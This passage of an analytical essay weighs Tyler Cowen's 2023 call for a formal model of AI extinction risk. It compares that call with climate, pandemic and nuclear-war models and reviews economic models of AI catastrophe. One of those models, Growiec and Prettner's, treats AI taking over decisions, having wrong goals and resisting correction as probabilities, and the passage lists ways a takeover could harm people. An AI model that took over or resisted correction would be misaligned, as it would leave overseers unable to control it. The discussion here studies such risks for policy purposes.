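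Cowen's fear of the state fits into the same calculation. Suppose the precaution also raises the chance of a lasting tyranny by one percentage point, and the tyranny would be a loss of 500. That adds 5 to the precaution's expected loss and raises the threshold from 5% to 10%. His fear of China matters even more. If an American pause raised the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 75%, as in Mowshowitz's example, it would add 250 to the expected loss and would be a mistake however likely catastrophe was to begin with.

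Some worriers would say that a loss of 1,000 is far too low, because extinction would also prevent all future generations. If the loss is a million, the same precaution is worth taking at any risk above 0.005%. But someone could claim a chance that small for almost any frightening scenario, including one in which the precaution itself leads to permanent tyranny. Very high stakes lower the threshold for acting on either scenario, so we still need evidence to choose between them.

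A formal model is one kind of evidence about *p*. Others include experiments on AI systems, expert judgement and comparisons with the past. Jones thought that experts taking the risk seriously was reason enough to study how much to spend on reducing it.

A missing model matters most to people whose estimates are already close to the 5% threshold. In the earlier example, the young person's estimate fell from 20% to 14% or 19% after they found no published model, depending on how surprising its absence was. Both figures are well above the threshold, so the precaution is still worth taking. Someone who starts at 6% would fall to about 4% in the first case and change their mind about the precaution, but only to 5.7% in the second.

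In these texts Cowen named neither a precaution nor a threshold, so it is hard to know how much evidence would have satisfied him. The worriers could also have been more exact, because "take AI risk seriously" might mean anything from monitoring a few companies to shutting down the whole industry.

### How Cowen treated the models he saw

We can test the charge by looking at what Cowen did when somebody showed him a model. If he only wanted a reason to carry on, we might expect him to ignore models or find a new objection to each one.

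The comments on *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* contain the only reported case from 2023, a small simulation that Cowen called cool but not actual evidence. He could be accused of raising the bar, though the simulation's author agreed with him. Cowen also looked at the simulation and replied, which counts a little in his favour.

The Manifold prediction market on whether Cowen would acknowledge a model was supposed to provide a public test. The forum discussion doesn't record how the market resolved after its October 2023 deadline. A NO would have told us little, because Cowen might have seen a model and rejected it, never have seen one, or have had no interest in commenting. A private reply like the one about the simulation wouldn't have counted either way.

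Better evidence comes from the 2024 Progress Conference, where Patel asked Cowen why AI wouldn't produce explosive economic growth. Patel brought up a model by Chad Jones whose main input is population. If AIs count as extra people and outnumber us ten to one, growth in such a model explodes. Cowen said he disagreed with the model because it was "far too much a one-factor model" and did not predict well. He argued that the world's effective population had grown a great deal, yet until the previous few years most fields had become less innovative. He also said that the data had not validated Paul Romer's growth model.

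Cowen said on EconTalk that people should treat models this way, by looking at the assumptions, comparing them with the facts, and deciding whether they like them. This approach also settles an argument from the forum, where a defender of the growth models had asked whether Cowen believed that AI would transform the entire economy. He expected a much slower transformation than these models allow, with AI adding about half a percentage point a year to growth. After 35 years, that would make the economy roughly a fifth larger than it would be without AI. The growth models were therefore relevant to his disagreement with the worriers, even though they don't model deaths.

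But he didn't support his own forecast with a model. He pointed out that interest rates and stock prices looked normal, that Jones himself was not predicting extremely fast growth, and that people who study how technologies spread never expect rapid takeoffs. These are reasonable grounds, but they are market prices and expert opinion, so worried people who cite expert opinion about extinction can fairly ask him to give that opinion some weight too.

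### What Cowen has said about catastrophe since

Less than three weeks after the EconTalk episode, Cowen used a June 2023 newspaper column, *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, to respond to the one-sentence statement from Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. The statement's signatories wanted governments to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Cowen wrote that he did not think AI's current path posed an extinction risk, but he gave no model for this and hardly any argument. The column is the best single piece of evidence for the charge that the request for a model shifted the burden of proof.

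Most of the column is about tactics. Cowen complained that the statement came without a white paper or any policy recommendations. He suspected that scientists who saw an asteroid coming would have specific ideas about how to deflect it. He was asking for a plan, which a formal model of catastrophe would not have provided. He also warned that talk of extinction would hand AI to national-security officials, who would want to speed up American research because their priority is to defeat foreign rivals.

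In the early 2024 interview with Patel, he called the risk that everyone dies "quite low". But he thought there was quite a high risk, with or without AI, that civilisation would collapse into something like the medieval Balkans, with far fewer people. He feared that energy would become so cheap that almost anyone could destroy things, and asked what the world would look like if it cost $50,000 to destroy a city with a nuclear weapon. Much like the predictions he had criticised, this one had a mechanism but no formal model.

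Later in the conversation, Cowen dismissed another gloomy theory, about the decline of democratic societies, as "a lot of words". He asked where the problem would show up in asset prices as it got worse. Patel asked him where his own prediction of cheap nuclear weapons showed up. Cowen replied that an index of expected stock-market volatility would rise at some point, though probably not soon. Patel said the index was surprisingly low and stable. People worried about AI could give the same answer about their own prediction, and it would be just as hard to test.

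Patel also asked what would have to be different for Cowen to agree with people who think AI risk is the main issue of our time. Cowen said it was already one of the main issues. He said he might hold very different views if he thought international cooperation was very possible, or that no other country could make progress on AI. He didn't think anyone could simply "legislate safety" in a world of competing states.

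Neither condition is about how likely an AI is to turn on people, so a perfect model of that might not have changed his mind about policy, though a model of competition between states might have. This makes it less likely that the request was a trick to win the argument, but also means the worriers could have done everything he asked and still not have persuaded him to support slowing AI development.

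By 2026 Cowen had become less confident in the future of economics. *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), a post on the blog New Savanna, discusses his new monograph, whose last chapter is about why marginalism will dwindle and what will replace it. Marginalism explains choices by what one more unit of something is worth, and it underlies most models of agents who choose under constraints. According to the post, Cowen regrets that intuitions from this tradition no longer seem to work in economics. His regret doesn't amount to withdrawing his 2023 request to Hendrycks, but it makes it harder to justify requiring a model of that kind before taking an argument about AI seriously.

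## Whether climate, pandemic and nuclear risks meet the same standard

On EconTalk, Cowen cited climate change and COVID as dangers with models that anyone can inspect and researchers test against data. Such models exist, but researchers have tested some parts far more thoroughly than others, and the parts about catastrophe least. Cowen did not mention nuclear war, although the Center for AI Safety's statement soon compared AI to it.

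### The physics of warming

Climate scientists and economists build quite different models. A physical climate model calculates how much heat greenhouse gases trap and how the air, oceans and ice respond. Scientists have published forecasts from such models since about 1970, so others can compare them with measured temperatures. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked seventeen of these forecasts in a 2020 paper, and ten matched the warming that followed. Some of the others were wrong because the modellers misjudged how much people would emit, which isn't a question of physics. When the researchers corrected for this, fourteen matched.

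These forecasts may be the best example of what Cowen wanted, but they cover only about one degree of warming, and a catastrophe would probably take much more. How much more to expect depends on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Without feedbacks, a doubling would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C. Feedbacks, such as melting ice that exposes darker ground, add to this. If *f* is their combined strength, the total is 1.2/(1 − *f*), which is 3°C when *f* is 0.6, 6°C when it is 0.8 and 12°C when it is 0.9. A modest error in estimating feedbacks can therefore make the predicted warming wrong by several degrees.

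The MIT economist Robert Pindyck looked at 22 studies of climate sensitivity that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had surveyed in 2007. Averaged together, the studies implied roughly a 5% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7°C. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, thought that even this figure implied more knowledge than anyone probably had. Scientists have since narrowed the range, and in 2021 the IPCC judged that climate sensitivity is very likely between 2°C and 5°C.

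### How DICE turns warming into lost income

To decide how much to spend on preventing warming, economists also need to know what the warming will cost. William Nordhaus of Yale has been developing the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy (DICE) since about 1990, and shared the 2018 Nobel prize for this work. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) described a new version in the same month as Cowen's first two requests.

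In DICE, people produce goods, production releases carbon dioxide, the gas warms the planet, and the warming destroys part of what people produce. An imaginary planner decides how much to consume, invest and spend on cutting emissions to make people as well off as possible over many generations. DICE therefore does model choice under constraints, though the only one choosing is the planner.

The damage comes from one short formula. If *T* is the warming since pre-industrial times in degrees Celsius, the share of output lost is

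0.003467 × *T*².

Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that 3°C of warming would reduce world output by 3.12%, and 6°C would reduce it by 12.5%. The 3°C figure combines 1.62% from a survey of damage studies, 1% from a study of tipping points, and 0.5% that they added on their own judgement, mostly for effects that nobody has measured reliably. The 6°C figure follows from their formula, in which doubling the warming quadruples the damage. They put a "warning label" on that figure because they calibrated the formula for warming of 1 to 4°C.

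In 2017, Nordhaus's *Revisiting the social cost of carbon* put the losses at 2.1% for 3°C and 8.5% for 6°C, so the estimate for 3°C rose by about half in six years. The earlier figures came largely from a survey in which Nordhaus and Andrew Moffat collected 36 estimates from 27 studies. After adding a quarter for damages the studies had left out, they estimated a loss of 2.04% at 3°C, with a margin of error of 2.21 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself.

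DICE also does little to model catastrophe. If output would otherwise grow by 2% a year, it would be about 7.2 times today's level after a century. A 12.5% loss from 6°C of warming would still leave it at 6.3 times today's level, so the formula rules out the possibility that 6°C would end civilisation.

### Pindyck's objection to the damage formula

Pindyck argued that we can learn "very little" about climate policy from models like DICE. He was less critical of the physics, where scientists at least have results to argue over. But he wrote that modellers can do little more than make up a formula for the economic damage, and that no economic theory determines what it should look like. They usually choose numbers that give small losses at 2 or 3°C of warming, because that is what most people expect. Nordhaus had supported his choice with an IPCC statement that 4°C might cost 1–5% of output.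 Pindyck called this "a bit circular", because the IPCC had taken that range from a survey of similar models.

He considered it meaningless to put 5°C or 7°C into such a formula. It is easy to see why. Suppose a rival economist agrees that 3°C costs 3.12% but makes damage rise with the fourth power of temperature instead of the square:

| Warming | Loss if damage rises with the square | Loss if it rises with the fourth power |
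|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 3°C | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4°C | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 6°C | 12.5% | 50% |

Up to 3°C of warming, the two damage formulas differ by less than the margin of error in Nordhaus's survey. At 6°C, one predicts an economic setback and the other a collapse, and nobody has observed an economy in a world that warm.

*Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) criticises the same formula for leaving out tipping points. An earlier DICE manual justified the omission by citing a 2008 survey of tipping points. The 2023 version includes some, but Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that it still may not reflect thresholds at 1.5 or 2°C.

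Pindyck also complained that modellers can get almost any result they like by choosing how to weigh the future against the present. Nicholas Stern, who reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government, chose numbers that imply a discount rate of about 2% a year if consumption grows at 2%. Nordhaus's numbers imply about 5.5%. Preventing $100 of damage in a century is worth about $14 today at Stern's rate and about 50 cents at Nordhaus's. This helps explain why Stern's work implied that a ton of carbon dioxide does more than $200 of harm, while Nordhaus put it at around $20 or less.

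Some economists wanted to repair the models by attaching probabilities to the uncertain numbers and running the models thousands of times. Pindyck (2017), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, replied that this "would buy us nothing", since nobody knows the right probabilities either. In 2013 he had suggested a simpler approach to catastrophes, in which economists and climate scientists would agree on a plausible range of disasters, give each a rough, subjective probability, and estimate the value of avoiding them. Carlsmith took a similar approach in his report on AI, which Cowen said did not come close to counting as a model.

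Pindyck did not think that bad models were a reason to wait. He compared cutting emissions to buying insurance, and saw a case for starting with a modest carbon tax and adjusting it later. The dispute still gave Cowen's position some support, because Pindyck could say exactly what was wrong with Nordhaus's argument once Nordhaus had written down a formula.

### Weitzman and the extreme tail

Martin Weitzman of Harvard thought economists were wrong to focus on the likeliest amounts of warming, because their conclusions might depend on very unlikely ones. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he started from 22 studies of climate sensitivity and allowed for the greenhouse gases that thawing soils would release. He estimated about a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming in the next two centuries or so, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called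 these ballpark figures.

He then proved what he called the dismal theorem. Its logic is a race between how fast disasters become less likely as they get worse and how fast they become more painful. Suppose that each time people's consumption falls to a tenth of its previous level, their misery grows about tenfold. (This is roughly true of a formula that economists often use, in which wellbeing is −1 divided by consumption.) Now compare two sets of probabilities:

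| Consumption falls to | Added misery | Probability, thin tail | Contribution | Probability, fat tail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0099 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.099 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0999 |

The contributions shrink quickly with the thin tail and add up to about 0.1, so an economist can ignore anything worse than the last row. With the fat tail, every further row adds another 0.1, so the total grows without limit.

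Weitzman's main point was that fat tails come from ignorance. Even if the true probabilities have a thin tail, we have to estimate their spread from limited data. Allowing for uncertainty in that estimate fattens the tail, and no finite amount of data removes the problem.

To get a finite answer, he had to assume a worst possible outcome and put a value on avoiding it. Economists often value a human life at about a hundred times consumption per person. With that figure and a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, his formula implies that society should give up a third of its consumption to remove the danger. If we value the survival of life on Earth ten times as highly, the answer rises to 83%, so the result depends heavily on a value that nobody knows how to measure.

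Weitzman concluded that the burden of proof lies with modellers who leave out the tail. He listed other possible catastrophes his theorem might apply to, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". He guessed that none was nearly as critical as climate change, but he admitted this was perhaps only intuition and gave reasons only for asteroids and genetically modified crops.

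### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, pointed out that Weitzman's formula makes zero consumption infinitely bad. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, but real societies accept tiny chances of ruin when removing them would cost too much.

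Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history. He measured how far output per person fell over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Falls of more than 15% were fairly common, mainly in poor countries, and falls of more than 50% made up about 1% of cases. But very large falls were rare enough that the theorem would apply only if people were about twice as averse to risk as Weitzman had supposed. He also argued from Antarctic ice cores that climate sensitivity can't be much above 12°C, which would cut off the tail.

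The argument from history is weaker than it looks, because it relies on a record of national disasters since 1950 that includes no global ones. A country whose economy collapses can usually trade with its neighbours, receive aid or send refugees abroad, but a whole planet cannot. Nordhaus's point about zero consumption is stronger, because a rule that requires us to spend a fortune on any conceivable disaster can't help us decide which disasters to prioritise.

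Weitzman (2009) had already answered part of this in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, where he noted that Nordhaus's own model used the same kind of wellbeing formula. If that formula gives absurd results in extreme cases, Nordhaus's results depend on it too. Weitzman added that economists extend the squared damage formula to high temperatures mainly because it is familiar and convenient.

The two men never agreed on how much the tail matters. Nordhaus said that the burden-of-proof claim needed qualifying, but he too wanted careful attention to extreme events, and his examples ranged from financial meltdowns to "robotic enslavement". Their dispute is a good example of what Cowen hoped for, because each man stated his assumptions and the other could attack them. It also shows that two leading economists with formal models can disagree about a catastrophe as deeply as people without models.

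### What the COVID models left out

The basic model of an epidemic dates from 1927, when William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick divided a population into people who can still catch a disease, people who have it, and people who have recovered. If *S* and *I* are the shares in the first two groups, then each day

new infections = β × *S* × *I*, and recoveries = γ × *I*.

Suppose each infected person would infect 0.24 others a day and recovers after ten days on average. Early on, each case leads to 2.4 more, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number. Infections grow until about 58% of people have caught the disease, because after that each case causes fewer than one new case on average. The epidemic then shrinks, but infected people keep passing the disease on, and about 88% of people catch it in the end.

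On 16 March 2020, a week before Britain locked down, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published projections from a far more detailed simulation that included households, schools and workplaces. They estimated a reproduction number of 2.4 and found that if nobody did anything, 81% of people in Britain and the United States would catch the virus, and about 510,000 would die in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Isolating the sick and shielding the old might halve the deaths.

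Imperial's projection of 510,000 deaths assumed that people and governments would not act, which its report called unlikely. They did act, so the much smaller number of people who died is not a fair test of the projection, though critics soon used it to call the projection a wild exaggeration. Even with distancing and vaccines, the United States had recorded about 1.1 million deaths by the spring of 2023.

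Programmers also attacked the quality of the code, but in June 2020 Stephen Eglen of Cambridge ran it and reproduced the main results. Later that year a group at Edinburgh reported in the *BMJ* that the simulation would have forecast Britain's first wave well if Imperial had used a reproduction number of about 3.5. So the model could forecast the spread of the virus accurately when given the right reproduction number and people's actual behaviour, but the number Imperial had used was too low.

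Economists objected that people's behavior was the part of an epidemic that most needed a model. The basic epidemic equations hold the transmission rate, β, constant however many people are dying. In March 2020, Martin Eichenbaum, Sergio Rebelo and Mathias Trabandt published a model in which people shop and work less to avoid infection. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson then used mobile-phone records to compare American businesses on either side of borders where the rules differed. Customer visits had fallen by 60%, mostly because people chose to stay away. Legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the drop.

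Suppose we change the basic model so that people cut their contacts by 10% for every 100 deaths a day. When deaths reach about 580 a day, contacts have fallen by 58%, each case leads to only one more, and deaths stop rising. The country gets a long plateau instead of the basic model's one enormous wave. Cowen wanted Hendrycks to make the same kind of correction when he asked for a model with people who stop investing in AIs that shirk.

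### Cowen's questions in April 2020

Cowen himself criticized epidemiologists' models on Marginal Revolution in April 2020. He thought epidemiologists underestimated how well people would adapt over time, for example by finding the best ways to have food delivered, which made their models too pessimistic. He also thought they ignored the foolish policy changes that impatient politicians make, which made their models too optimistic. He admitted that most of economics has similar problems.

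He then asked how much the epidemiologists earned, whether bad news was good for their salaries, what they scored on graduate school entrance tests, and which way they leaned politically. He also asked how well their past predictions had turned out and whether they understood uncertainty as well as a top econometrician would. Many readers found these questions insulting, though any forecaster ought to welcome the one about past predictions.

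Cowen had therefore applied a similar standard before, in 2020, when he asked epidemiology, a respectable science with models and data, to account for people's choices and show its record. But he said in the same post that he had not been criticising the epidemiologists' mainstream advice to lock down. He was willing to accept very costly precautions against a danger whose models he thought badly incomplete, yet in 2023 he told people worried about AI that they were too ready to give up freedom for a risk without a model.

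Cowen might reply that the virus was already killing people, so nobody needed a model to know it was dangerous. That is a good reply, but it makes observation the reason for acting and the model less important. His opinion of the lockdown era had also soured by 2023. In his column *Second-guess AI 'experts'*, Cowen (2023) complained that America had kept its schools closed far too long and done more economic damage than necessary, often with public-health experts as the dominant voice. A reader could conclude that good models of infection do not guarantee good policy.

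### Whether anyone can model the chance of nuclear war

No accepted model gives the probability of nuclear war. Pindyck used nuclear war as his example of a catastrophe that people had to analyse without reliable data or models. He wrote that analysts during the Cold War asked what could plausibly happen, and that their work was still useful because it helped governments judge the benefits of arms control.

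People have tried to calculate the probability of nuclear war. In 2008 Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for cryptography, estimated the chance of a war growing out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. He counted three events in fifty years that could have started such a crisis, or 0.06 a year. He assumed that a third of such events would lead to a crisis, that between 10% and 50% of those crises would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that between 10% and 50% of those uses would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a probability of between 0.02% and 0.5% a year.

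The upper figure is twenty-five times the lower one, and history does little to narrow the gap. The chance of getting through seventy years without such a war is about 70% at 0.5% a year and about 99% at 0.02%, so seventy years of peace between nuclear powers would be unsurprising either way. Hellman and Carlsmith used the same method. Hellman's first number has a little more history behind it, but most of the rest are based on judgement.

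Formal reasoning can also help explain how a nuclear war could start when neither side wants one. Thomas Schelling, who taught Cowen at Harvard, described a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to. Schelling applied this reasoning to countries with nuclear weapons in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

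Suppose a country loses 100 if its rival strikes first and nothing if neither attacks. If it strikes first, it loses only 40, because it destroys most of the rival's missiles on the ground. If it thinks there is a chance *p* that the rival is about to strike, its expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, so it does better to attack whenever *p* is above 40%. If both countries hide their missiles in submarines, a first strike no longer disarms the rival. The attacker then loses 95, so attacking makes sense only if *p* is above 95%.

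Schelling concluded that a country can be safer when its enemy's missiles are harder to destroy, because an enemy who doesn't fear losing them has less reason to fire them in a panic. He also argued for better communication between Washington and Moscow, which set up a direct line in 1963. These are “outs” of the kind Cowen hoped to find for AI, and Schelling could identify them without knowing *p*.

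Samuel Dylan Martin would leave the chance of a war over Taiwan to war games and experts, and he made a similar point about nuclear weapons. Physicists can model fission and fusion, but nobody has a mathematical model of whether Iran's leaders will decide to build a bomb. For COVID, there were equations for the infection but looser claims about how the public would respond, and many of those claims turned out to be wrong. Martin doubted that the lack of a mathematical model of leaders' decisions would lead Cowen to say nuclear war has no model, and he thought a fair model of AI catastrophe would also combine equations with looser claims.

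Martin also pointed out that economists can't model how governments would respond to waves of climate refugees, but researchers can ask experts. His comparison with nuclear war has a weakness, because experts on war already know that a nuclear weapon can destroy a city and only have to judge whether leaders will use one. In 2023 people still disagreed about whether an AI could ever take over, as well as whether it would try.

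### Whether Cowen asked more of AI

Three of the four things Cowen asked for separate these dangers clearly. (Refereeing does so less well, since Imperial's report influenced governments before any journal had assessed it.)

| What the model describes | Explicit assumptions | Agents who choose | Tested against data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming from greenhouse gases | Yes | No, emissions are put in | Yes |
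| Economic loss from moderate warming | Yes | Yes, a planner | Weakly |
| Economic loss from extreme warming | Yes | Yes, a planner | No |
| The spread of an epidemic | Yes | In economists' versions | Yes, for waves that have happened |
| The probability of nuclear war | Yes, in estimates like Hellman's | No | No |
| AI catastrophe, in Carlsmith's report | Yes | No | No |

If Cowen only wanted something people could examine and dispute, work on AI risk already offered that in May 2023. A climate formula that Pindyck considered made up is no better tested than Carlsmith's six probabilities, but it is more useful in one respect, because anyone can put in a different temperature or policy and see how the result changes.

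If he wanted a model of the catastrophe itself that researchers had tested against data, he was holding AI risk to a standard that neither extreme warming nor nuclear war could meet. Pandemics come closest because there have been many, though none has come near ending humanity.

But Cowen was right to notice that scientists had tested the first part of the story for climate change and COVID, from emissions to warming or from one infection to the next, so the guesswork began later than it did for AI. In 2023, AI researchers had measured how performance improved with computing power, but they had little data on whether more capable systems would pursue goals of their own or escape human control. It was reasonable to ask for such evidence, which an economist's model could then use much as DICE uses the physics of warming.

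## What economic models of AI catastrophe assume and what they derive

Economists who model AI catastrophe have no equivalent of the physics that climate economists borrow to model warming. They can assume a number for the danger, or try to derive it from the goals of companies, customers and AI systems. Most existing models assume the chance that AI turns against people and derive something else, such as how careful companies will be or how much risk is worth taking.

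### A race between developers

The oldest of these models predates Cowen's request by ten years. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked how careful rival teams would be if each wanted to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

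Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But if it would have won anyway, which has a chance of 1/*n*, it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = μ/(*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

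The result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues was that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

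A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When every team's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close behind, because the runner-up could otherwise overtake it by taking slightly more risk.

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, the best of five teams is seldom weak enough to need to take risks. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

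So this model derives the carelessness and assumes that carelessness is deadly. Armstrong and colleagues say that they assume a definite probability of disaster, and the AI in their model makes no choices. A sceptic can lower the assumed risk, for example by supposing that skipping every precaution leads to disaster only one time in ten. In the two-team race with μ and enmity at 1, the teams then take no precautions, because they have less to fear, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 10%.

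The model also produces “outs” of the kind Cowen hoped for. Teams can merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims, which lowers *n* or *e*. Cowen could have found most of what he asked of Hendrycks in this model, except that developers make the choices rather than customers.

### How much risk faster growth would justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Chad Jones asked instead how long society should keep using an AI that makes people much richer but might kill them all. He lectured on his models days after Cowen's EconTalk interview.

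In his first model, each year of using the AI raises consumption at a rate *g* and brings a chance δ that everyone dies. People should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches

*v* = *g*/δ.

An extra year of AI raises consumption by *g* but brings a chance δ of catastrophe. The loss is measured by *v*, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 a person, so *v* starts at roughly 6. If *g* is 10% and δ is 1%, people should keep using AI until *v* reaches *g*/δ, which is 10.

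How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more, which economists measure with γ. When γ is 1, *v* rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold for *v* to go from 6 to 10. When γ is 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level, so *v* reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57%.

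| γ | Years of using the AI | Consumption multiplies by | Chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If δ is 2%, *g*/δ is 5, which is below the starting value of 6, so people should switch the AI off at once whatever γ is. Raising δ from 1% to 2% therefore cuts the time the AI should run from forty years to zero, and Jones says that both values of δ are “completely made up”.

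His second model avoids choosing a value for δ. It treats extinction as a single gamble at the start and calculates the largest risk worth taking:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth is worth little risk when γ is 2 because a person's wellbeing is 6 today on Jones's scale and can never exceed 7. Infinite consumption would therefore add only a seventh of the maximum. Ordinary growth would have delivered about half of that, which leaves a gain of 1/14, or 7.1%, of the maximum.

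Longer lives can justify a larger risk because they are the same kind of thing as the lives at stake. Jones imagines a world where a million people are born each year. If AI doubles their life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the population eventually doubles from 100 million to 200 million. Someone who values future people as much as present ones, and whose wellbeing has an upper limit, might then accept a risk of extinction approaching one half. Without longer lives, the risk that person would accept falls towards zero.

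Neither model includes a mechanism by which an AI would kill anyone. The first takes the risk as given, and the second calculates a limit to compare that risk with. The models are useful because they can show why two people who agree on the danger disagree about what to do. For example, one of them may value extra wealth more. Jones points out that his calculation treats a tenth of the population dying as equivalent to a 10% chance that everybody dies, though many people would consider that chance of extinction much worse.

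### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming anyway. If *s* is the share of income that society spends on making it safer, the best choice satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life.

American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 times a year's consumption. Jones assumes a 1% risk and first supposes that spending 1% more would reduce that risk by 0.01% of its size. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 1.8%, so even this pessimistic case suggests spending nearly 2% of national income.

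His main calculation uses more optimistic assumptions about safety work: half of the risk is removable, and spending a whole year's national income would remove half of that part. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of its income every year for a decade. This figure counts only people already alive. It rises to 29.5% if they also care about one future generation as large as their own.

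None of the numbers about AI comes from data, so Jones varied them in ten million simulations. The best share to spend was 8.1% on average, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or when money does little to reduce it. For example, if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1% and everything else stays the same, the best share is zero.

Jones compares this with COVID, when Americans gave up about 4% of national income in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, which makes the large figures seem less strange. But people could see that staying at home reduced infections, whereas nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces extinction risk. The effectiveness of that research is a critical assumption in Rodrik's sense, and it is at least as uncertain as the risk itself.

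### Four probabilities and a planner

Growiec and Prettner come closest to putting a full account of AI catastrophe in one paper. Jakub Growiec had already called existential risk a “blind spot” for growth economists. In *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, Growiec (2024) started from the view, which he argued for in prose, that extinction was the default outcome unless someone found a way to align AI with human interests.

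Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the danger into four probabilities. Transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability *p*₁. It takes over the important decisions with probability *p*₂, and has the wrong goals from the start with probability *p*₃. If its goals are right at first, *p*₄ is the probability that it can't be corrected when circumstances change. The chance of doom is

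*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ + *p*₁ × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄.

If all four are 50%, this comes to 19%. Setting them to 100%, 30%, 30% and 50% gives 20%, but describes a different world, in which powerful AI certainly comes and people probably keep control of it. Growiec and Prettner match such combinations to the published estimates of well-known people, including Hendrycks, but they warn that the four numbers are their own rough guesses. Like Carlsmith's report, the formula makes disagreements easier to locate but doesn't settle them.

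They then describe five ways things go wrong after a takeover. The AI may care about something other than people, or its goal may leave out something people need, such as fresh water. Its goal may include something lethal, the side effects of rapid growth may build up, or the AI may stop working once people depend on it. In the second case, the harm follows from the faulty goal, as in the example of food and clean air, but the takeover and the faulty goal are both assumed.

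Most of the paper is about how much risk an ideal planner would accept for faster growth. In one central example, growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year, the planner discounts the future at 3%, and γ is 1.5. The planner would then accept at most about a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. (The text has 0.0028%, but the table lists 0.0028 as a probability.) If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner accepts the faster growth only if extinction is at least 196 years away.

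This is far stricter than Jones because the paper values life much more highly. The paper's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones. Using Jones's value and changing nothing else would raise the acceptable risk to about 16%.

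So the difference between 0.28% and 16% has nothing to do with AI. Growiec and Prettner say their finding that the world spends too little on AI safety is robust, and they did try many growth rates, discount rates and values of γ. But the low tolerance for risk in their main example depends heavily on a value of life that most economists would find enormous. At the other extreme, when γ is 0.7 and growth is fast, their planner often builds the AI at any risk short of certain extinction.

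### A trader that can kill

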